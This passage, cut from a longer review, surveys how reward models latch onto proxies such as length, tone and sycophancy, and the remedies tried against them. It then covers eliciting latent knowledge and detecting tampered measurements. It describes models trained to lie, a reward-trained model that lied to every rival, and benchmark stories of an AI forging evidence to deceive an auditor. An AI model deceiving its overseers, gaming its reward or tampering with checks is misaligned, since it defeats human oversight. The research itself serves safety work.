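where the two losses are the copies' current losses on that pair. Suppose the main model is undecided, with a loss of 0.69. If the text-only copy ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 3, its loss is 0.05 and the weight is about 0.07. If it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin, its loss is 3.05 and the weight is about 0.81, twelve times as much. Developers discard the text-only copy after training.

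Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models gained less, 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 with 4 billion. This method reweights examples instead of slowing the training of a whole encoder, as gradient modulation does, so it also works when both kinds of evidence pass through shared layers.

Li, Wen and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each question and had GPT-4o grade the choices. In three of nine combinations of training data and benchmark, the ordinary reward model's choices scored lower than unselected answers. In one of these, with RLHF-V as training data and MM-Vet as the benchmark, unselected answers scored 43.4, the ordinary model's choices 39.9, and the reweighted model's choices 44.5. Reweighting beat ordinary training in all nine combinations,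 though the scores come from GPT-4o, which is itself a learned judge.

The method requires someone to identify the proxy and build a model that uses only that proxy. It is easy to hide an image from a model, but the company would need a model that receives an answer's tone without its content. The method would also find few pairs to reweight if tone almost always predicted the preferred answer.

### Length, in both directions

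Length is the best-known proxy in reward models for text. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models often favoured longer answers even when those answers weren't more helpful (cited in Moya, Matlia and colleagues, *Selective Tie Learning*, 2026).

Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues collected short correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and wrong solutions of about the same length. They had a language model lengthen the correct solutions to 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but usually preferred the lengthened correct solution to the wrong one. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was long, and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

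The reversal suggests that the bias depends on the data. So does the variation among image datasets, since the preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs. We can't tell from these percentages whether annotators preferred length itself or whether the longer answers were better. The model's own tendencies matter too, since the reward models in the feature-strength study relied on the same style features that models had favored when trained on labels.

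Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's final-layer activity over verbose answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p of unit length. They then replaced each activity vector h with

h − (p · h) p,

which removes whatever lies along that direction. This narrowed the gap between long and short correct solutions without lowering accuracy on the short ones.

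When the researchers used the same method to remove the hedging direction, every reward model scored direct answers higher on questions where it could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher on questions where it couldn't. The models must already have contained some usable information about correctness, which their penalty on hedging had obscured. Sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles were harder to correct this way.

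### Sycophancy and the labels that contain it

A sycophantic answer agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether public reward models favor such answers. For each prompt that contained a user's bias, it sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, scored them with the reward models, and measured the share of prompts on which the agreeing answers had the higher average score. That share was similar across benchmarks and reward-model architectures.

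*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) provides direct evidence that the labels can be at fault. It fitted a reward model that scores answers on named criteria and gives each criterion a weight, so the weights show what it rewards. The preferences came from Gemma, an open Google model, which judged answers by Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Gemma had apparently favoured sycophantic answers, although the weight could also be positive if those answers tended to have some other quality that the criteria missed.

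Readable weights also make correction simple. Penalising the sycophancy criterion more heavily made the trained models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This held in three models and extended to kinds of text that were not in the training data.

In other experiments, researchers added the proxy to the data themselves. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test sets, 30% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones had the phrase. An ordinary reward model averaged 59.2% on these test sets, 11.4 points below one trained and tested on clean data.

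Much of that reliance was reasonable given the training data. In pairs where only one answer had the phrase, that answer was preferred 94% of the time. The ordinary model predicted clean human preferences with only 70.6% accuracy, so the phrase was better evidence than the model's assessment of the answers. The experiment shows how much a phrase that predicted preferences in training can harm a reward model once it stops predicting them, but it isn't evidence that reward models favor agreeable phrasing.

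### Judging an answer without the question

Whether an answer is correct depends on the question, so a reward model has to use the question to judge correctness. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested leading reward models on several reasoning datasets and concluded that they reward solutions more for internal consistency than for answering the problem.

Preference data may encourage reward models to ignore whether an answer fits the question. Both answers in a pair were written for the same prompt, so both are usually on topic, and relevance seldom distinguishes the better one. Even if annotators read every question carefully and labeled every pair correctly, the data would still contain few examples of a coherent answer to the wrong question.

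Current reward models don't ignore the prompt entirely. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) took answers to prompts that mention a person's race or gender and rescored the same answers after changing only that detail. Each answer scored higher under the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. These differences are small, since a lead of 0.15 corresponds to a 54% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. Sensitivity to the prompt is unwelcome here because it rewards a policy for tailoring its answers to the user's race or gender. The experiment doesn't test whether the model would give a lower score to a solution that answers a different problem.

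Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tried to strengthen the link. They trained a decoder to reconstruct an internal representation of the prompt from the answer alone, and used the reconstruction error s as a sign of how far the answer strays from what the prompt asked. The training loss becomes

−log σ(r_w − r_l + k(s_w − s_l)),

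where k sets the strength. If the preferred answer fits the prompt better, the added term is negative and the pair gets more gradient weight. When the scores are equal, for example, an added term of −1 raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.73, and +1 lowers it to 0.27. With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%.

The decoder ranked original answers above restyled versions 87.7% of the time but couldn't distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, so it measures relevance rather than quality. Refusals of harmful requests also look off-topic, so the researchers turned off the adjustment when the preferred answer's error was much larger than the rejected answer's. Their theory assumes that the unwanted features are independent of the prompt. This is doubtful for sycophancy, because it echoes something in the prompt, and for hedging, because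 it should be more common on hard questions.

### Training on ties

A more general remedy starts from a theoretical result by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats changes in the policy's log-probabilities as scores. In their simplified model, the difference between two answers' scores is

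β(θ_c · Δφ_c + θ_s · Δφ_s),

where β is a constant. Δφ_c is the difference in core features, such as correctness, and Δφ_s is the difference in spurious features, such as tone. The θs are the learned weights. Even if the labels follow only the core features, θ_s can become nonzero in two ways. Preferred answers may have more of the spurious feature on average, or differences in the spurious feature may correlate with differences in the core features and so inherit their predictive power. Both are properties of the data's distribution, so collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove them.

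*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) concludes that preference training makes models care about every feature that correlates with true value in training. But if annotators' choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with scores linear in the core features, the best fit to unlimited data would put no weight on other features. So a model will keep relying on other features only if the core features fit the labels imperfectly or training stays close to its starting point. Real reward models probably meet at least one of these conditions.

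The proposed remedy adds ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in other ways, with the "preferred" label assigned at random. Averaged over both labellings, the loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal. Its gradient with respect to the margin m, the difference between the two scores, has size ½ tanh(m/2). If tone alone creates a margin of 5, the gradient is 0.49, more than 70 times the gradient weight of an ordinary pair that tone already fits. As tone loses influence, the model fits the ordinary pairs less well, so the training signal for correctness recovers.

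Ties would be cheaper for the company to make than counterexamples, because it wouldn't need to know whether an answer was correct. It could rewrite the answer in another tone and label the two versions a tie. But this would teach the judge that tone never matters, which is wrong if a hedged mistake is better than a confident one.

Ties can also work against proxies that nobody has identified, if someone can recognise equally good answers that differ in many respects. The quality of that judgement limits the method. One exchange in the comments on the tie training post considers a company that can judge only whether an answer looks good after careful inspection. Ties chosen that way would make the policy rely less on looking good at a glance, but couldn't train it to do more than look good to a careful inspector. The guarantee also depends on a stability assumption about training.

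In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues select ties by the absolute difference between the model's scores for the two options. They keep the ties with the largest differences, because the model learns nothing from a tie it already scores equally. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two planted proxies. In the first task, the model recommended one of two hotels. The better choice depended on features such as price, distance and star rating, while seven other fields, such as the age of the building, only correlated with it. In the second, the safer of two answers was always the preferred one and usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed both correlations.

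In the hotel task, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. The corresponding figures in the emoji task were 68.4% and 59.3%. In the hotel task, 300 selected ties gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones. The labels followed the intended features in both tasks, so the results are evidence about learner bias, and some of that bias remained in the emoji task. The researchers made the ties by replacing the seven fields or deleting the emojis, and they acknowledge that natural data would need reliable ways to make such changes.

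Assigning labels at random may not be the best way to use ties. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the DPO loss to allow the label "equally good". On translation and summarisation, they could then add tied pairs to the training data without the drop in performance they saw with ordinary DPO on the same pairs.

### Separating causal from spurious factors

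Another group of methods tries to isolate the features that determine quality and to score answers only on those. CausalRM, the method of Yang, Yang and colleagues, converts the language model's representation of an answer into two sets of numbers, one "causal" and one "non-causal", and computes the score from the causal set alone. A second predictor tries to recover the preferences from the non-causal set, and training changes the representation so that it can't. A reconstruction loss stops the two sets from discarding most of the information.

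With CausalRM, accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 83.0% to 85.6% in maths and from 59.7% to 62.3% in dialogue. The gains were larger after policies were trained on the reward models' scores. On unfamiliar maths benchmarks, policies answered 89.6% of problems correctly when trained with CausalRM and 83.1% with an ordinary reward model, compared with 80.0% before this training.

It isn't obvious why the causal set should contain only causes. Training makes this set predict the preferences and removes predictive information from the other set, so a proxy that predicts the labels would belong in the causal set. A separate penalty on how much information the causal set carries works against the proxy. In the experiment with the planted phrase, the ordinary model lost 11.4 points, CausalRM lost 1.7, and an earlier method with a similar penalty but no second set lost 4.0. Limiting the information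 may therefore account for most of the improvement.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that such a separation is possible under certain conditions. Their first theorem applies when the developer can measure a stand-in for the spurious attribute, such as length. If the data vary enough, the method can then recover the underlying factors that are statistically independent of that measurement. But in the company's data, correctness and tone agree 99% of the time, so they aren't independent, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method can recover correctness.

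Instead of such a measurement, the second theorem requires several annotators whose judgements depend on different factors. If one annotator uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, the method keeps the factors they share, 3 and 4. This yields the intended factors only if every annotator uses all of them and no spurious factor influences everyone. Ng and colleagues state that a spurious factor shared by all annotators would be indistinguishable from a true one. Confident tone may well be such a factor, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive text.

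In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) instead list the shortcuts and correct for several at once. Their method, PRISM, requires a larger score difference when two answers are similar in length, tone and other named attributes. This gives such pairs more gradient weight, and the model has to use other differences to separate them. A second term penalises the squared correlation between the score and each attribute. They report consistent gains on unfamiliar preference data.

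The correlation penalty can penalize a judge for tracking correctness. If half of the company's 1,000 answers are correct, a perfect judge of correctness would have a correlation of 0.98 with tone, because correctness and tone usually agree. The penalty would discourage judging by correctness almost as much as judging by tone. A dataset with more answers where the two disagree would reduce this conflict.

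### When penalising one proxy strengthens another

Most of these remedies target a proxy that someone has already identified. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a successful correction can make the policy worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model, minus a penalty for each token of the answer. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less predictive of which answers were right. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

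Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Dropping hedges saves tokens and also raises the score from a reward model that rates hedged answers lower. This readily explains the rise in confidence. The loss of accuracy is much larger, and some of it may have a simpler cause, such as the policy leaving out useful working or alternative answers to save tokens.

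Other side effects are plausible because proxies are correlated with one another. The researchers had eight models respond to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

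Ordinary tests of a reward model can't reveal this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can get identical results on a fixed set of answers whether it later succeeds, shifts the bias or removes something useful, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The cases in the proof differ only in the policy's starting behaviour, which determines the answers it later produces. To find out which outcome occurs, a developer has to train a policy on the corrected scores, or use them to select answers, and then measure both true quality and the proxies that the correction did not target.

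They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting. One of the five had proposed a length calibration, which in the researchers' own test cut the average correlation between length and score, pooled across all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy's answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark after calibration, and three had a stronger length bias than before. Another of the five was Fein and Lamparth's projection method, which improved results with four of five reward models and worsened them with the other.

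Correcting several attributes at once covers more of the attributes a reward model is likely to rely on instead. *BiasReducer* (2026) measures how strongly a reward model depends on each of several named attributes and selects which to reduce for each new dataset. But a developer who tests the corrected model only on a fixed set of answers would still miss a shift to an attribute outside the list.

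### Reward errors that do no harm

A reward model's accuracy is also a poor guide to the policy it will produce, because errors differ in their effects. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs for one prompt. In the simplest case, the policy's tendency to produce output y grows at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V),

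where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. A good but rare output can therefore grow more slowly than a mediocre but common one.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 30%, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.16. The best output's probability grows at a rate of 0.0084 and the mediocre one's at 0.102, twelve times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near such mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. If a faulty reward model scored the mediocre output at 0, the average would fall to 0.01 and only the best output's probability would grow, so the error would speed up learning.

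Other errors make little difference. If an output's mistaken score is below the policy's initial average, the output usually doesn't become more likely, so the error is harmless unless the output was actually among the best. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces also have little effect, because each output's influence on training is proportional to its probability. But the initial probability below which such errors are harmless shrinks exponentially with training time, so a rare exploit that is harmless in a short run might matter in a long one.

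The proofs assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a language model. Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on language models, weighting each ranking error by how much harm the theory predicts. These weighted scores usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

The distinction matters for the two kinds of error that the company's judge makes, which can do different amounts of harm even if each is counted as one misranked pair. Giving a hesitant correct answer a low score may do little harm to accuracy if the policy also produces confident correct answers that can replace it. Giving a confident wrong answer a high score is more dangerous, because training makes that answer more likely whenever its score is above average.

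## Training a model to report what it knows when the labels come from people

Annotators mark an answer as good when they believe it is correct. Their beliefs agree with the truth on questions they can check, but can be wrong on the rest, which makes the labels wrong too. The annotator's belief is therefore another proxy for correctness, and unlike tone, it matches every label, including the mistaken ones.

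### A vault with two possible reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building that uses many sensors and actuators to guard a diamond. A network called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good.

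To predict the footage correctly after tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, and in this sense it "knows" that the footage is misleading. The designers add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple scenarios where people can tell what happened.

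Two reporters fit these labels. The direct translator finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts them into an answer. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. Both answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. They disagree when the diamond is gone but the footage shows it in place, and people can't label those cases.

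If people make mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator, because it reproduces the mistakes. Marty and colleagues' compression account implies that enough mislabelled questions would favour the human simulator even if it took more bits to describe.

### Which reporter is easier to learn

With perfect labels, the outcome depends on which reporter is easier to learn. The direct translator seems easier, because the predictor has already computed what happened. The translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's whole model of the world and reason with it.

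But the human simulator's complexity depends only on people, whereas the translator's grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, a translator may need a very complicated function just to count the people in it. For a large enough predictor, simulating a person could be simpler than translating. Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument about computing time. The translator saves time by reusing the predictor's reasoning. But if a person needs little reasoning to answer the training questions, the simulator's computing time stays fixed while the translator's keeps growing with the predictor.

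Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes last, while the translator can read off the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as either fact is settled would be faster than an honest one.

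*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among outcomes consistent with the footage.

These worst-case arguments describe predictors for which a training method would fail, but don't estimate how common such predictors are. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a pretrained model probably represents both many facts and what people tend to believe about them. Pretraining could therefore make either reporter easier to learn.

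### Models fine-tuned to give false answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe trained on truthful answers still finds the truth when the model's answers are false. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and, when it contained "Bob", to make a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

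The researchers then trained linear probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. In the training prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model was about to give were the same, so a probe could learn either. They measured success as the share of a gap recovered:

(AUC of the probe − AUC of the floor) / (AUC of the ceiling − AUC of the floor).

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels, and the floor is that of a probe trained on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

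The best method's results varied widely by topic. In the harder test, it recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but 40% on science questions. The kind of fine-tuning also mattered somewhat. Mallen and colleagues mostly used fine-tuning that makes small, restricted changes to the model. When they updated all the weights instead, the share of the gap recovered by the best method fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

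The result favours the direct translator, but the experiment didn't test it against the human simulator, because the labels on Alice's prompts were correct and Bob's mistakes didn't match them. The proxy was the model's own forthcoming answer, and a probe that avoids that proxy may still learn the beliefs of the people who label its data.

### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studied a setting closer to the vault problem. Each example in its four datasets has several measurements that are supposed to show whether some outcome occurred. The measurements always match the truth in a "trusted" set. In an "untrusted" set, some examples have all positive measurements even though the outcome did not occur, and the training data don't identify these examples. The task is to score real successes above fake ones.

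| Dataset | Outcome to detect | How every measurement can mislead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object remains in a Python list after some code runs | The code changes the functions that report shine, hardness and name | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story will reach its profit target | The AI plans to deceive the auditor, for example with a forged bank website | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
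| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Other conditions trigger similar edits | The best technique beat the baselines but was well below a probe trained on the truth |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | A wrong program passes all the listed tests | No technique beat the simple baselines |

The paper contradicts itself about the diamond result, saying in one place that the techniques come close to matching a probe trained on the truth and in another that they don't.

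On the stories, probes trained on the trusted set did worse than chance, meaning they tended to score fake successes above real ones. A reporter that followed only the measurements would have scored the two alike, because every measurement is positive in both. These probes had learned some other feature, so the human simulator isn't the only wrong reporter that training on easy questions can produce.

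The technique that worked best on the stories and the text properties used failed attempts at tampering. When some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably gone wrong, even if nobody knows what. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to separate those cases from ones with consistent measurements, then used it to look for signs of tampering where every measurement was positive. This requires tampering that sometimes fools only some of the sensors, because the probe needs those cases as training examples.

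The models may also have lacked the knowledge that the probes were meant to find. Even training with true labels gave poor results on function correctness, and Roger and colleagues consider this lack of knowledge the main reason for the low scores. They used fixed datasets, so nothing in the experiment trained a policy to evade the detectors.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Researchers can't score a method on questions whose answers nobody knows, so they use questions with known answers and withhold those answers during training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generalised to multiple-choice questions and to summaries. This is good evidence that a truth probe can transfer between formats, but only for answers that people could have checked.

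*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested models on deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task that models do much better than people. Five annotators were only 60% accurate on the test questions and 53.8% on the examples used for prompting. Prompting a model with their labels drew out less of its ability than a method that used no human labels and searched for a consistent set of labels that the model could predict from one another. But that method did no better than guessing when the researchers ranked poems by a private preference involving the sun, since the model had no basis for connecting the sun with a poem's quality.

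The best recent evidence against easy transfer comes from Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested label-free methods and a probe trained on the easy task of judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. When school maths problems included a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

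The prompt for political statements asked whether each claim was factually correct. The answers still matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy with every method except ensembles of one kind of probe. These tests used only Llama 3.1 8B, without letting it reason before answering, and it may not have known whether many of the claims were true.

In one of the most encouraging results, the same study's number-comparison probe separated safe from malicious computer commands with an AUC of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B, although its training data contained no commands. In the 8B model, the AUC was 0.67. Training on easy questions can therefore transfer to a very different task. But the same method failed on the political claims, and a developer without correct answers would have no direct way to tell whether it had worked.

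### What the model already represents

The intended signal seems to do better in these results than in the text-feature rankings, where lying was among the weakest features. This may be because the quirky models already represented the correct answers. A probe that Mallen and colleagues trained with true labels on Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so the false answers had barely disturbed this information. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions also did better in more capable models.

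A model must represent the truth to report it, but representing it isn't enough. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward lied to every rival. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on ally prompts had an AUC of 0.006 on rival prompts, because it ranked them almost perfectly by the false answer the model was supposed to give. Adding rival prompts labelled with the true bit to the probe's training data raised the AUC to 1.000.

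The added prompts are counterexamples, and they show that the information was already available. Adding them doubled the training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the counterexamples. Successful decoding also doesn't show that the model used the information, since image networks can represent features without using them. Pushing Gemma's activations along the truth direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

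Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found that probes may track whether the model judges an answer correct, even when the training labels record whether it is correct. Lu had four models answer questions and then judge their own answers. Lu trained probes on correctness in maths and tested them on film facts, and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to score wrong answers that the model had judged correct above correct answers that it had judged wrong, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

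This might count as success if the probe is meant to report what the model believes, but it is a failure for the company's judge, because the probe would approve wrong answers that the model believes. Lu selected questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers, so the study doesn't show how often the conflict arises in ordinary use.

### Which layer the probe reads

Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while some on later layers switched to Bob's answer, possibly because late layers have to prepare the model's output. They therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance. A developer can apply this rule using only Alice's prompts.

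Jayabahu's results support this explanation when the prompt states the bit. The ally-trained probes that failed at the final layer had an AUC of 1.000 at earlier ones. But an early layer may just hold a copy of the prompt. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In one such test on Gemma, ally-trained probes never exceeded an AUC of 0.551 at any layer sampled, although probes trained on both kinds of prompt could read the bit at deeper layers. This result is less conclusive because the model answered only 73% of ally prompts correctly.

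Ordinary validation doesn't reliably show which feature a probe has learned. Jayabahu tested two probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and both classified every held-out ally prompt correctly. But on the same rival prompts, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The choice of layer can't explain the whole difference from the text-feature rankings, because lying stayed near the bottom of those rankings at every depth. An earlier layer may help separate the truth from the model's output, but a proxy such as tone is present in early layers too.

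### How the contrast is built

The most important difference is probably in the training examples. In the text-feature contests, the proxy always changed with the intended feature, so the probe learned the sum of the intended feature's effect, **a**, and the proxy's effect, **b**, and followed the larger. In the quirky experiments, every training prompt contained Alice's name, so the cue cancelled out, however strong it was, and left only **a**.

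Some of Mallen and colleagues' probes also compared two versions of each question, one with "true" appended and one with "false", which removes much of what is specific to the question. This raised the recovered share from 68% to 75% for one type of probe and from 69% to 72% for another. These gains are small, so what varies with the labels seems to matter more than using such pairs.

This also helps explain the failures Canavan and colleagues found. Without labels to specify which feature to follow, a method can again follow the strongest one. The number-comparison probe did have labels, but political leaning didn't vary in its training data, so nothing in those data would have trained it to ignore politics. If its truth direction **a** overlaps with the direction **b** for political leaning, each political claim's score includes the term **a** · **b**, which may outweigh the contribution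 from truth.

The company can also keep tone from indicating which answers are correct by balancing it across correct and wrong answers. Balancing the annotators' beliefs is harder, because it requires correct labels on questions that the annotators get wrong. Experts could supply some of these labels. Training a judge on them would penalize it for copying the ordinary annotators' mistakes, but not for copying the experts' own mistakes.
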